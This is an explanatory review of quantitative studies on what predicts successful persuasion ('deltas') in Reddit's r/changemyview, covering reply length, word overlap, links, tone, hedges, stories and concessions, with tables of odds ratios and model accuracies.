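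Dambanemuya and colleagues suggest that successful challengers first explore other people's viewpoints and then combine them into a stronger argument. But winners had written only about two replies on average, which gave them little chance to explore. The timing of the measurement offers a simpler explanation. Just before a delta, the winning reply has often had no answer yet, because the delta is the answer, so it raises the winner's ratio of replies written to replies received. The matched challenger's replies may already have been answered. The same objection applies to the suggestion that posters use network position as a mental shortcut, and posters never see these scores anyway.

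The researchers also calculated how much each winner's position in the discussion changed between the delta and the end, and subtracted the change for the matched challenger over the same period. Winners gained about 2.2 more incoming replies than their matches and wrote about 0.9 more themselves. The gain in incoming replies was almost the same when the researchers excluded responses to the winning comment, so the extra attention extended to the winners' other comments.

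A delta may therefore make a challenger prominent, and anyone who measured prominence only at the end of a thread could mistake an effect of persuasion for its cause. Dambanemuya and colleagues make no causal claim, because nobody assigned the deltas at random. A challenger in the middle of a lively exchange might have drawn more replies even without a delta.

### Experienced challengers

People who challenge many views have higher success rates. They might improve with practice, or they might have been better from the start and kept going because they were succeeding. Tan and colleagues took everyone who had tried to change at least 16 views and split each person's attempts into four equal, chronological groups. Success rates did not rise from the first group to the last. They also did not noticeably increase with the number of past deltas beyond the first four or five.

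Frequent challengers appear to have been good to begin with, but two things could hide an improvement. Tan and colleagues point out that experienced challengers may come to prefer harder posts. An early delta may also encourage people to continue, so a group chosen for its persistence would include many who started with a lucky win. The group's first attempts would then overstate its initial ability.

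Papakonstantinou and Horne (2023), in *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView*, compared people at the top of the forum's all-time leaderboard with users who were equally active but less persuasive. Matching on activity matters because the leaderboard counts total deltas, so people could climb it just by replying often. The top persuaders more often supported their claims with outside evidence and used moral reasoning. They wrote longer comments, used less informal language, and were more likely to overlap with the poster in content. They also went back and forth more with others.

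These results would make sense if challengers had already formed their habits of arguing before they joined the forum. Someone who already looks up sources and answers objections would do well from the first attempts, and someone who argues carelessly might not improve with practice. The forum also provides little useful feedback, because deltas are rare and challengers who fail seldom learn why. Still, 16 attempts is few by the standards of the leaderboard, and the top persuaders may have acquired their habits over hundreds of threads.

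The top persuaders go back and forth more than others do, which is also compatible with the failure of very long exchanges. They could average more replies just by writing a second or third where others stop at one.

It is less certain that these habits earned the deltas, because people at the top of the leaderboard also have a high status shown beside their names. *Influence via Ethos* (2020), an analysis of more than a million online debates, estimates that reputation increases persuasion even after allowing for the text of the argument. In *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery tested this on r/changemyview by hiding status at random. Posters may also be more willing to answer high-status challengers, in which case some of the top persuaders' extra back-and-forth would result from their reputation.

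## Wording, length and formatting

Challengers cannot control whether a poster is still reading when they arrive, but they can choose how to word their replies. Tan and colleagues used their matched pairs to see which wording was associated with a delta when two people answered the same post with similar claims. They did not try to classify the reasoning itself.

### Guessing which reply won

For each matched pair, Tan and colleagues asked which of the two replies had changed the poster's mind. They did this once using only the root replies and once using everything each challenger wrote in the line of argument, since a challenger may win the delta with a later reply. Before doing so, they deleted any edits that users had marked as later additions, because these could have revealed the answer.

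The researchers then measured dozens of features of each reply, from its number of words to its use of italics, and tested each feature separately in the 3,456 training pairs. They used a paired t-test, which takes the difference between the winning and losing replies in each pair and checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. Because a few of these dozens of features would pass by luck alone, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests.

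To test how well the features together predict success, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the training pairs, with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero. While tuning it, they kept all pairs from the same original poster together, so that the model could not do well by recognising a poster it had already seen. They then ran it only once on the 807 held-out pairs, because researchers who try many versions on their test data can end up choosing one that fits it by luck.

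### New words and shared words

The most predictive features compare a reply's vocabulary with that of the post it answers. Tan and colleagues measured this overlap in four ways, all of which count each distinct word once, however often it appears. One is the Jaccard index, which they had also used to match the two replies with each other.

In the example below, the post has 50 distinct content words. A short reply has 20, and 5 of them also appear in the post. A long reply has 60, and 9 of them appear in the post.

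| Measure | Definition | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | Number of shared words | 5 | 9 |
| Reply fraction | Shared words divided by words in the reply | 5/20 = 0.25 | 9/60 = 0.15 |
| Post fraction | Shared words divided by words in the post | 5/50 = 0.10 | 9/50 = 0.18 |
| Jaccard index | Shared words divided by words in the two texts together | 5/65 = 0.08 | 9/101 = 0.09 |

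The long reply uses more of the post's vocabulary, so its post fraction is higher. But most of its extra words don't appear in the post, so its reply fraction is lower. Because the Jaccard index combines these opposing effects, it hardly changes with length.

Real pairs follow the same pattern. Dambanemuya and colleagues report averages for matched winners and losers in the 2016 corpus. The winners wrote more, and they had a higher post fraction than the losers (0.271 against 0.241) but a lower reply fraction (0.245 against 0.285). Their Jaccard indices were almost equal, at 0.129 and 0.132. Winning replies therefore appear more similar to the post than losing ones by post fraction, less similar by reply fraction, and about equally similar by Jaccard index.

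Tan and colleagues calculated each measure three times: for content words, for function words such as "the" and "but", and for all words. Winning replies had a lower reply fraction and Jaccard index for content words. They had a higher Jaccard index for function words and used a larger share of the post's function words. Tan and colleagues conclude that persuasive replies differ from the post in content while matching it more closely in function words.

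The result for function words is probably a side effect of length. A language has only a few hundred function words, so a longer reply uses more of them and shares more with any post. The reply fraction, which falls as replies get longer, was lower for winners in function words too.

The result for content words is more informative, because a reply that uses different content words has probably raised something the poster did not mention, as the warning about resentment between departments did in the thread on teachers' pay. Each winner is matched with the losing reply closest to it in vocabulary, which rules out the possibility that the losers were answering some other question. Chen and colleagues, who paired replies at random and included length in their regression, still found an odds ratio of 1.15 for dissimilarity to the post. However, word overlap is a crude measure of new ideas, because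 a challenger who writes "salary" where the poster wrote "pay" counts as using different words even though the idea is the same.

### Longer replies and higher counts

Winning replies are also longer. Dambanemuya and colleagues report that winners wrote 441 words on average and matched losers 305, though individual challengers varied widely. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well language models understand persuasion, uses 200 pairs of Reddit comments. In 33 of them, the successful comment was about five times as long as its rival, or longer. Those 33 were a quarter of the pairs in which the successful comment was the longer one, which implies that it was longer in roughly 130 of the 200 pairs.

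This difference in length affects much of what Tan and colleagues found about word choice. Winning root replies contained more hedges (expressions of uncertainty such as "it could be"), more personal pronouns, more examples and more question marks. They also contained more positive words and more negative words, which would be odd if either kind of emotion were helping. But a text that is 44% longer will normally contain more of everything. Dividing the averages from Dambanemuya and colleagues by the average number of words removes most of the differences:

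| Feature | Winners, per challenger | Losers, per challenger | Winners, per 100 words | Losers, per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 8.0 | 5.7 | 1.82 | 1.88 |
| First-person pronouns | 8.0 | 5.9 | 1.82 | 1.93 |
| Positive words | 12.4 | 8.6 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Negative words | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
| Phrases such as "for example" | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Question marks | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
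| Links | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.028 | 0.025 |

These rates are approximate, because averaging each reply's own rate could give somewhat different figures. But they suggest that winners used emotional words and examples about as often as losers, and asked questions less often. The raw counts don't support advice to hedge more or give more examples.

### Cutting both replies to the same length

Because the pairs are not matched on length, Tan and colleagues cut the longer root reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one and compared the two again. Any feature that still distinguishes winning replies from losing ones must reflect something besides length.

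| After cutting | Features |
|---|---|
| Still associated with winning | Different content words from the post, more links, calmer words, "the" as a larger share of all words |
| No longer significant | Hedges, personal pronouns, negative words, phrases such as "for example" |
| Associated with losing instead | Positive words, number of words shared with the post, share of the post's words that the reply covers |
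| Impossible to measure in cut text | Sentences, paragraphs, question marks, italics, bold type, bullet lists |

The apparent match in function words belongs in the third row, because winning replies shared fewer function words with the post than losing replies of the same length.

As Tan and colleagues warn, a feature that drops out of this test may still matter, because cutting the longer reply to the length of the shorter one can remove much of its text. The winner is the longer reply in about 60% of pairs, so the test usually compares the opening of the winning reply with the whole of the losing one. If one reply is five times as long as the other, four-fifths of it is cut, including the final paragraph, where the challenger may have put their best example.

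The same flaw makes the result for content words more convincing. Tan and colleagues divided replies into quarters and found that both winners and losers begin closer to the post's wording and then move away from it. Keeping only the opening of a reply should therefore make it look more like the post. Winning replies lost their later parts more often than losing ones, yet they still resembled the post less. The result for links also holds even though cutting removes any links that a challenger put at the end.

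### How well wording predicts a delta

The accuracies on the held-out pairs show how much these features are worth in practice. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the model uses | Root replies | Root replies cut to equal length | Everything the challenger wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Overlap with the post | 65% | about 64% | about 71% |

Tan and colleagues also tried a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a reply but ignores their order. On root replies it was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the overlap features. Of the 807 pairs, the overlap features picked the winner in about 525 and the bag of words in about 481, while random guessing would have been right in about 404. Adding style features, such as links, calmness and formatting, to the overlap features hardly improved the result.

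The higher figures in the last column partly reflect the poster's engagement, since a challenger writes more in total when the poster keeps answering.

So even the best of these models picks the wrong root reply in about one pair in three. The task is also easier than the one a challenger faces, because exactly one reply in each pair succeeded, so the model does not have to predict whether a poster will give a delta at all.

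Ten years of progress in language technology have not improved on these accuracies. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, returned to the 2016 pairs and tested several methods on 800 held-out ones:

| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Features from the 2016 study | 63.8% | 60.4–67.0% |
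| 29 features that a language model found by comparing replies | 62.6% | 59.4–66.0% |
| Text embeddings | 61.6% | 58.3–65.0% |
| Number of words | 59.3% | 55.9–62.8% |

An embedding is a long list of numbers (here 3,072) that a neural network produces to represent a text's meaning. It can capture far more than a word count can, but it improved on counting words by only about two percentage points. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but no method comes close to identifying winners reliably. One likely reason is that a delta depends heavily on things outside the two texts, such as what the poster already believed, had already read or was willing to concede that day.

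### Newer threads

All the results so far on the forum's replies come from the 2016 corpus. For *An Inclusive, Real-World Investigation of Persuasion in Language and Verbal Behavior*, Ta, Boyd and colleagues collected root replies posted between January 2013 and October 2018. Only 0.61% of them had directly won a delta from the original poster. The researchers kept all of these and added a similar number of losing root replies, drawn at random from the same threads, for a total of 9,020. The sample overlaps in time with the older corpus, so it is a partly independent check.

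Ta and colleagues chose about fifteen features that earlier research had linked to persuasion and entered them into one regression, with a penalty that discards those adding little to the others. Five remained. They then estimated odds ratios for these five, allowing for the fact that replies to the same post, or by the same challenger, tend to have similar outcomes:

| Feature | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
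| Number of words | 1.23 |
| Reading difficulty | 1.10 |
| Analytical language (more articles and prepositions, fewer pronouns and adverbs) | 1.10 |
| References to oneself | 0.92 |
| Lexical diversity (distinct words divided by total words) | 0.54 |

The association with length therefore also appears in newer data. The result for self-references also fits the older pairs, in which winners used more first-person pronouns in total but fewer per 100 words.

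Lexical diversity has the largest association with success. Ta and colleagues suggest that repeating words helps readers connect the parts of an argument. But lexical diversity also falls as a text gets longer, because writers reuse more words. A 100-word reply might contain 70 different words, a ratio of 0.70, while a 400-word reply by the same person might contain 200, a ratio of 0.50. Tan and colleagues also found lower ratios in winning replies, but the difference reversed when they cut the replies to equal length. The odds ratio of 0.54 for lexical diversity is thus probably in large part another effect of length, and the 1.23 for the number of words understates how strongly length is associated with success. When Ta and colleagues combined length, low diversity and reading difficulty into a single score, its odds ratio was 2.25.

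The evidence on reading difficulty is less consistent. Tan and colleagues found no difference between winning and losing root replies. For whole lines of argument, they describe the winning ones as more complex, but their results table shows a lower school-grade level for the winners, which would mean they were easier to read.

### Effort, information or bulk

A longer reply might win because it contains more information, because its writer took more trouble, or because it looks substantial. A poster persuaded by the extra information is weighing arguments, but one persuaded by the reply's appearance is taking a shortcut that any challenger can exploit by padding.

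Longer replies may be more persuasive because they have room for more reasons. In *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (2020), an experiment on the design of online discussion, participants who saw a word-count cue produced 6.50 arguments on average, compared with 5.05 among those who did not. This suggests that encouraging people to write at length can bring out more substance. Information also seems to matter more than rhetoric in experiments with persuasive chatbots. Stafford reports in *Language models are persuasive* that the amount of information in a conversation predicted how far it shifted people's views, whichever strategy the chatbot was told to use.

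Ta and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving more arguments was more persuasive even when the arguments were weak. Readers may count the points without checking them, and would then be using length as a shortcut for judging the reply, even though a longer reply does contain more claims.

The clearest evidence that length alone can persuade comes from language models. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), one model tried to persuade another by showing it the reasoning behind its answer. This persuaded the listening model in 65.8% of cases. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, the rate was still 62.3%, and when they replaced it with one sentence repeating the conclusion over and over, the rate rose to 70.9%. Longer filler also persuaded more often than shorter filler. A human poster would notice a page of filler, so the result does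 not carry over directly to the forum, but it shows that extra length can persuade even when it adds no content.

Effort could also explain the association between length and deltas. Someone who spends an hour on a reply will probably write more, but will also read the post more carefully and choose better points. If that care is what persuades, a careless challenger would gain nothing by writing more. Some posters may also award deltas to long replies as thanks for the effort.

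Researchers cannot easily separate these explanations using the forum's records, because the same replies tend to be long, careful and full of reasons. They could count the distinct arguments in each reply and check whether length still predicts success among replies with the same number. A stronger test would be to randomly assign posters to receive either a short argument or a padded version of it.

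### Links and formatting

Links are the best-supported style feature in the 2016 study. Winning replies contained more of them, both in total and per word, and both differences held in the truncation test. Chen and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.16 for links in a regression that also included length. In Guo and colleagues' model of whole discussions, links had the second-largest weight, after position.

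Yet links can explain few deltas, because most challengers don't use any. In the pairs that Dambanemuya and colleagues analysed, winners used 0.12 links on average and losers 0.08, so at most 12% of winners and 8% of losers linked to anything. In at least four-fifths of the pairs, then, neither challenger used a link.

Tan and colleagues also found that links to commercial (.com) addresses were more clearly associated with success than links to PDF documents or university sites. They suggest that .com links may do better simply because they are so common, since rare features seldom reach significance. The result therefore doesn't show that posters prefer commercial sources to academic ones.

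By contrast, one student thesis, *Exploring linguistic markers of persuasion in r/ChangeMyView*, reports that winning comments contain fewer credible links and numerical references than losing ones. This result carries less weight than the agreement among the larger studies. The thesis may also be measuring something different, since the links it classifies as credible are only one kind of link.

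The evidence that formatting helps persuade is weaker. Reddit users mark italics, bold type and lists with simple symbols, so researchers can recover them from the text. Winning root replies had more italics, bold type and bullet lists, but not more numbered lists. When Tan and colleagues divided these counts by reply length, only italics remained significant. Length may account for most of the pattern, since longer replies need more lists and emphasis, and Tan and colleagues could not apply the truncation test to formatting. Chen and colleagues, who included length in their regression, found an odds ratio of 1.06 for formatted replies, which narrowly missed significance. In the pair about speed limits, the reply with the numbered list lost.

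### Calmer language

To measure intensity, Tan and colleagues used published ratings of each word's arousal, which range from calm words such as "librarian" to exciting ones such as "terrorism". They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them over all the content words in a reply. Winning replies used calmer words on average, and the difference remained after the replies were truncated. It was clearest at the start of the reply.

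The difference is too small for a reader to notice from one reply to the next. In every quarter of a reply, the averages for winners and losers all lie between about 0.396 and 0.402. The difference could also reflect subject matter as much as tone. A challenger who calmly mentions terrorism gets a higher score than one who rants about librarians. Matching on vocabulary reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

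Two other ratings, concreteness and dominance (how much control a word suggests), did not distinguish winning replies from losing ones. Both kinds tended to begin and end with abstract language and to be more concrete in the middle.

The newer data give some support to the advice to stay calm. Ta and colleagues grouped words into a negative emotional dimension and a positive one, and replies that scored higher on either were less likely to win, as one would expect if posters wanted reasons. The odds ratios were 0.89 for the negative dimension and 0.92 for the positive one, and the first would lower a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 47%. But arousal was not a main component of either dimension, and none of the five features left in their final regression measured emotion.

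### Hedges and definitive words

Two studies of the forum, both using the 2016 corpus, seem to disagree about whether challengers should sound confident. In their 2016 study, Tan and colleagues found that winning replies contained more hedges. They note that a hedge could weaken an argument by signalling doubt or make it easier to accept by softening its tone, and their result appears to support the second effect. Chen and colleagues found that definitive words, such as "certainly", "nothing" and "anyone", were associated with success, which they attribute to the conviction those words convey.

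Most of the disagreement disappears once length is accounted for. Winners used more hedges because they wrote more. Per 100 words they used slightly fewer than losers, and the difference in counts did not remain after truncation. In a second regression by Chen and colleagues, which used 40 of the features from the 2016 study, the number of hedges had no detectable association with success (*p* = 0.86).

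That second regression is weak evidence against any particular feature, because none of the 40 features, including the number of words, was significant for human posters after correction for multiple tests. When a regression contains many measures that rise and fall together, such as words, sentences, paragraphs and articles, it cannot separate their effects, and all of them can look unimportant. The result does show that the 2016 list should not be read as 40 features that each make a reply more persuasive independently of the others.

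The evidence for definitive words is not strong either. Their odds ratio was 1.07, which would raise a reply's chance of persuading from 50% to just under 52%. In the newer data, Ta and colleagues tested hedges and words expressing certainty, and neither remained in their regression model.

The word lists may also measure something other than confidence. "Nothing" and "anyone" indicate how broad a claim is, not how sure the writer is of it. A challenger who writes "this might not apply to anyone under 18" adds to both the hedge count and the confidence count. Good replies may well combine a firm main point with careful exceptions. Testing whether confidence itself persuades would require replies that make the same claim for the same reasons and differ only in how certain they sound, which naturally occurring pairs almost never do.

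## Evidence, stories, concessions and tone

A program that counts words cannot easily detect whether a reply cites a study, tells a story or grants the poster a point. Some researchers have therefore labelled replies by hand, or trained software on hand-labelled examples, to see which kinds of argument are associated with deltas. However, annotators often disagree about the labels. Challengers also choose their arguments partly in response to how the poster is behaving, so a feature of a winning reply may result from the poster's change of mind rather than cause it.

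### Evidence and moral questions

Priniski and Horne (2018), in *Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View*, collected 500 of the forum's top threads, with more than 100,000 comments. They measured evidence by counting links to outside websites and documents, and statistical terms such as "data", "stats" and "%". They counted deltas from any reader, not only from the original poster. Threads with more links had more deltas, even after the researchers controlled for the number of comments. Threads with more statistical terms also had more deltas in total, but did not clearly have more comments that won one.

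These are totals for whole threads, so they don't show that the comments with links won the deltas. Going by the averages from their models, about 6% of all comments contained a link, compared with about 15% of those that won a delta. That fits the idea that evidence persuades, but winning comments are also longer and so have more room for links.

The subject of a thread may matter too. In a thread about speed limits, a challenger can look up crash figures, and a poster who has made a factual mistake can see that they were wrong. In another of the 500 posts, the poster argued that Luigi is the superior Mario brother, a claim that would be hard to challenge with links. If factual questions attract links and are also easier to concede, threads with more links will have more deltas even if nobody reads the sources.

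Priniski and Horne also compared social and moral topics, such as US military spending, with all other topics, such as whether thank-you cards are a waste of money. Earlier research had suggested that people resist changing beliefs central to their identity. The percentages below come from converting the coefficients in their models.

| Per thread | Social and moral topics compared with others | 95% interval |
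|---|---|---|
| Comments | 30% more | 28% to 32% more |
| Comments with links | 21% more | 8% to 35% more |
| Statistical terms | 3% more | 4% fewer to 12% more |
| Deltas | 12% fewer | 31% fewer to 12% more |

Priniski and Horne conclude that people cite considerably more evidence on social and moral issues but are hard to convince. The figures only weakly support this. Threads on these issues contain more links mainly because they have more comments; the share of comments with a link is about the same as elsewhere. The interval for deltas is consistent with no difference. A clearer gap appears only in some of the models that hold evidence constant. For example, among threads with the same number of comments containing links, the social and moral ones had about 16% fewer comments that won a delta.

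If moral questions are somewhat harder to argue about, one reason besides identity may be that facts alone don't settle them. For example, people can agree on the figures for military spending and still disagree about how much is too much.

### Labelling claims and reasons

Counting links does not distinguish between the ways challengers use them. In *Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises*, Hidey, Musi and colleagues (2017) labelled the arguments themselves in 78 threads from the 2016 corpus. In each thread the poster argued with a single challenger, and half of the threads ended in a delta. Eight students marked the claims, which state the writer's position, and the premises, which give reasons for a claim. Crowd workers then sorted both into types, using labels from Aristotle for the premises.

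| Part | Type | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rational evaluation | A judgment based on reasoning or credible sources | 15.8% |
| Claim | Interpretation | An explanation or prediction | 8.7% |
| Claim | Emotional evaluation | A judgment based on feelings or subjective beliefs | 7.3% |
| Claim | Agreement | Shares another person's view | 2.5% |
| Claim | Disagreement | Rejects another person's view | 2.3% |
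| Premise | Logos | Appeals to reason, for example with facts | 44% |
| Premise | Pathos | Appeals to emotion or to something readers identify with | 29% |
| Premise | Ethos | Appeals to experience, expertise or reputation | 3% |

In a thread about patriotism, one writer answered "yes" (agreement) but added that serving the common good and supporting your country are often the same thing (interpretation), because in a country as large as the United States, most acts that serve the common good also support the country (logos).

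Appeals to reason and emotion often appeared in the same sentence in these threads. Only about half of the sentences contained a premise, yet 44% appealed to reason (logos) and 29% to emotion (pathos), so at least 23% must have done both. One of the researchers' examples of pathos is a warning that overused antibiotics will threaten the next generation, which is also a factual prediction. Challengers seldom relied on their own credentials or experience (ethos).

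Hidey and colleagues report several significant differences between winning and losing threads in the types of claims and premises they contain. They had only 39 threads of each kind, so these differences need testing in larger studies. The labels for claim types are also unreliable. Crowd workers' labels agreed with an expert's at 0.73 for premise types but only 0.46 for claim types, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Workers tended to label an interpretation as an evaluation when it contained an emotive word.

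### Which sentences are open to attack

A good reason achieves little if it addresses a point the poster's view does not depend on. *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments* (Jo, Bang and colleagues, 2020) examined which sentences of a post challengers attack, and which attacks succeed. In posts from 2014 to 2019, the researchers counted a sentence as attacked if a direct reply to the post quoted it or contained a sentence that shared at least four content words with it. They counted the attack as successful if that reply, or a comment beneath it, won a delta. They excluded replies that quoted more than three passages from the successful attacks, because some of the targets had probably played no part in earning the delta. Challengers attacked about 200,000 sentences, about 7% of them successfully.

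One poster, who suggested that the United States was heading for conflict, began by admitting to anxiety about recent events. The poster then presented the expulsion of sixty Russian diplomats as a sign of aggression, noted that President Trump had appointed people who favoured regime change in North Korea, and warned of outcomes from an economic downturn to a nuclear holocaust. Successful challengers addressed these claims rather than the anxiety. One replied that expelling diplomats is not very aggressive, because Russia can simply replace them. Another pointed out that the American attitude to regime change in North Korea had been consistent, and a third called the predicted outcomes implausible.

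The sentence about the diplomats is open to attack because it supports the poster's conclusion and a challenger can dispute what the expulsion means without denying that it happened. When two of the researchers examined 156 attacks, they found that only 12% objected that a sentence was false. More often the challenger argued that the sentence was true but did not support the main claim (19%), that it overlooked cases pointing the other way (18%) or that it had exceptions (17%).

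Challengers do not always attack the sentences where attacks most often succeed. The first column of the table gives the odds ratios for whether anyone attacks a sentence, and the second gives those for whether an attack on it succeeds.

| The sentence… | Odds ratio for being attacked | Odds ratio for success once attacked |
|---|---|---|
| asks why or how | 1.77 | 1.27 |
| has a negative tone | 1.34 | 1.00 (not significant) |
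| states a hypothetical | 1.29 | 1.07 (not significant) |
| makes a prediction | 1.22 | 1.02 (not significant) |
| gives a definition | 1.04 (not significant) | 1.32 |
| expresses confusion | 0.97 (not significant) | 1.29 |
| tells a personal story | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| cites a source | 0.53 | 1.17 |

Challengers tend to attack negative sentences and predictions, but these attacks succeed no more often than attacks on other sentences. They tend to avoid sentences that cite a source, though attacks on those succeed slightly more often. Jo and colleagues suggest that posters reconsider when a fact they thought they had evidence for turns out to be doubtful.

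This could also reflect who the challengers are. If most challengers leave citations alone, those who attack them may be the ones who know the subject or have read the source, and they might have won whichever sentence they chose. Jo and colleagues say a causal study would have to separate the challenger's skill and reputation from the choice of target. The effect is small in any case, since an odds ratio of 1.17 would raise a 7% chance of success to about 8%.

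Sentences were also more open to attack if they resembled statements on Kialo, a website where users collect arguments for and against short claims. For example, Kialo had a statement making much the same point about the Russian diplomats. Doubling the number of matching statements went with 7% higher odds of a successful attack. Perhaps familiar controversies are easier to attack because the objections already exist.

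Neither people nor software can reliably predict which sentences in a post will be successfully attacked. Jo and colleagues gave three undergraduates posts that each contained at least one successfully attacked sentence. The students' first choice was such a sentence 28% of the time, the same rate as BERT, a language model. Picking at random would have been right 19% of the time, and picking the longest sentence 22%. Leaving all the measures of tone out of a simpler model did not reduce its accuracy, which suggests that what a sentence claims matters more than how heated it sounds.

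*Attentive Interaction Model* (2018), an earlier study led by Yohan Jo, has more direct evidence that the choice of target matters. Its neural network learned to find vulnerable passages in the poster's reasoning, and successful challengers addressed those passages more often than unsuccessful ones. But the network used only the original post and a single comment, and weak passages in the post may no longer matter once a discussion moves on to new points.

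### Stories and personal experience

Personal stories are hard to refute because other people usually can't check them. They can also be good arguments. In one thread that Nabhani and colleagues reproduce, the poster called "be yourself" totally useless advice. A challenger described going on dates and acting like the person they thought their date wanted. Their parents, some friends and finally a date had to give them this exact advice before it "clicked". The poster gave a delta. The story works as evidence here because the advice only has to have helped one person for "totally useless" to be false.

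To study stories on a large scale, Nabhani and colleagues asked seven students to label 620 posts and comments from discussions rich in stories. The students agreed only fairly well on what counted as a story, so the researchers trained their models to predict the share of annotators who would see a story in a text. They applied the models to 963,253 comments and related the scores to deltas, controlling for length and for differences between individual posters and commenters.

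A rise of one standard deviation in the story score had an odds ratio of 1.57, which would take a 1.1% chance of a delta to about 1.7%. Nabhani and colleagues then entered five narrative features into one model:

| Feature | Meaning | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Refers to past events but leaves the reader wanting missing details | 1.82 |
| Suspense | Hints at later events and delays the outcome | 1.16 |
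| Event sequencing | Arranges events in time | 1.06 |
| Agency | Centres on clear characters who drive the action | 1.03 |
| Surprise | Adds something unexpected that changes the reader's picture of events | 0.89 |

They conclude that a story persuades mainly by engaging the reader, and that its structure matters less. However, the result for surprise is fragile. Its odds ratio rose to 1.51 when they recorded each feature only as present or absent. They attribute this to the information lost in a yes-or-no measure, but features that tend to occur together are also hard to separate in a regression.

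The comparison group is a larger problem. Half the comments in this version of the corpus have 59 words or fewer, and many are jokes, brief questions or remarks in side conversations. The researchers removed comments by moderators, automated accounts and deleted users, but do not mention removing the original posters' comments, which cannot win a delta. The typical losing comment had a very low story score, so a high score may partly separate developed replies from passing remarks. Controlling for length may not fully correct for this. Comparing stories within matched pairs of root replies would be a fairer test.

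Other evidence is less favourable to stories. Nabhani and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one led by Nabhani, that found little connection between stories and deltas on the forum. They point out that the earlier studies used a classifier that only detects whether a story is present. But their own yes-or-no measure gives an odds ratio of 1.86, so the use of a graded scale cannot fully explain the difference in results. Ta and colleagues found that writers referred to themselves slightly less often in winning root replies than in losing ones, which would be surprising if personal stories were a major advantage.

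### Knowledge, similarity and trust

A story can also signal that the challenger has been in the poster's position. *The language of opinion change on social media*, by Corrado Monti and colleagues, examines such social signals. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, which emphasises what a speaker is trying to do with a message. The researchers used language software to score comments for several kinds of social intent, then compared comments that won deltas with those that did not.

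Expressions of knowledge, similarity and trust were most strongly associated with a change of view. In the thread on teachers' pay, a challenger might have expressed knowledge by explaining how schools recruit, similarity by mentioning that they had also taught science, and trust by accepting the poster's account of local shortages. (These examples are invented.) Appeals to power and expressions of support were also associated with deltas. *In Knowledge we Trust*, a short article about the study, presents the main result as one that Habermas predicted.

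The result for knowledge agrees with Priniski and Horne's finding about evidence. The result for similarity is harder to interpret. Posters may use similarity as a shortcut, listening more willingly to someone who seems like them. But a challenger who shares most of a poster's outlook probably disagrees with less of the view, and so asks for a smaller change.

Monti and colleagues also found that expressing conflict can accompany a change of view, especially in reply to someone who is already being confrontational. Freeborn and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about direct challenges.

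### Ten rhetorical moves

Freeborn and colleagues cut each thread at a random point and asked a language model to forecast, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether the poster would change their mind. A model also described the strategies in each reply in a word or two, producing more than 1,700 phrases. With a model's help, the researchers reduced these to ten categories. The model then marked which of the ten categories each reply used. The researchers used the forecasts and these labels together to predict deltas.

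| Move | Coefficient | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Granting a point or offering a compromise | +0.86 | <0.001 |
| Showing empathy or gratitude | +0.39 | <0.001 |
| Citing authorities or one's own expertise | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Appealing to emotion or attacking the person | +0.02 | 0.805 |
| Setting limits or making exceptions | −0.10 | 0.519 |
| Redefining terms or recasting the issue | −0.11 | 0.086 |
| Offering other explanations or counterexamples | −0.14 | 0.157 |
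| Using logic or evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions or arguments | −0.37 | <0.001 |
| Dodging criticism or changing the subject | −0.48 | <0.001 |

A coefficient of 0.86 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4, and −0.37 to one of about 0.7. These conversions are only a guide, because each move's association with deltas could vary with the forecast in the model.

Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a concession shows the poster how much the two sides already agree on, so that the poster can weigh the rest of the argument on shared assumptions. A direct attack may instead bring up the background beliefs on which they differ most, and those beliefs could reasonably lead the poster to read the same evidence differently. Freeborn and colleagues do not conclude that posters prefer kindness to reasons.

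The small negative coefficient for evidence may only appear to contradict Priniski and Horne, because the category also covers analogies and general appeals to logic, and Freeborn and colleagues warn that the model may have credited replies for merely mentioning evidence. "Challenging assumptions" is also a broad category, covering both pointing out a flaw and dismissing an argument. The forum's rules require every root reply to challenge the post or ask a clarifying question, so the coefficient for "challenging assumptions" cannot mean that challengers should stop disagreeing.

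### What a concession does

Linguists define a concession more narrowly. Musi and colleagues describe an argumentative concession as a sequence of three moves:

1. One person makes a point.
2. The other accepts that the point is valid.
3. The second person then asserts something that may conflict with it.

One example of an argumentative concession is "You have noble goals, but there are very real downsides". "Although it is December, there is no snow" has the same grammar but isn't argumentative, because it only reports something unexpected that anyone can see. Theorists of rhetoric have long held that argumentative concessions persuade because they make the speaker seem fair and soften a disagreement that might otherwise embarrass the listener.

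Musi and colleagues tested this on winning and losing lines of argument from the 2016 corpus. They focused on "but", "though", "however" and "while", which make up about 85% of the words and phrases that might introduce a concession. An expert labelled one sample of sentences containing these words, and crowd workers labelled two more.

| Sample | Concessions in winning lines | Concessions in losing lines |
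|---|---|---|
| Expert | 99 | 130 |
| Crowd workers, first sample | 78 | 101 |
| Crowd workers, second sample | 85 | 83 |

Overall, 45% of the concessions came from winning lines, as did about 42% of all uses of the four words in the corpus. A word such as "but" was therefore about as likely to introduce a concession in a winning line as in a losing one.

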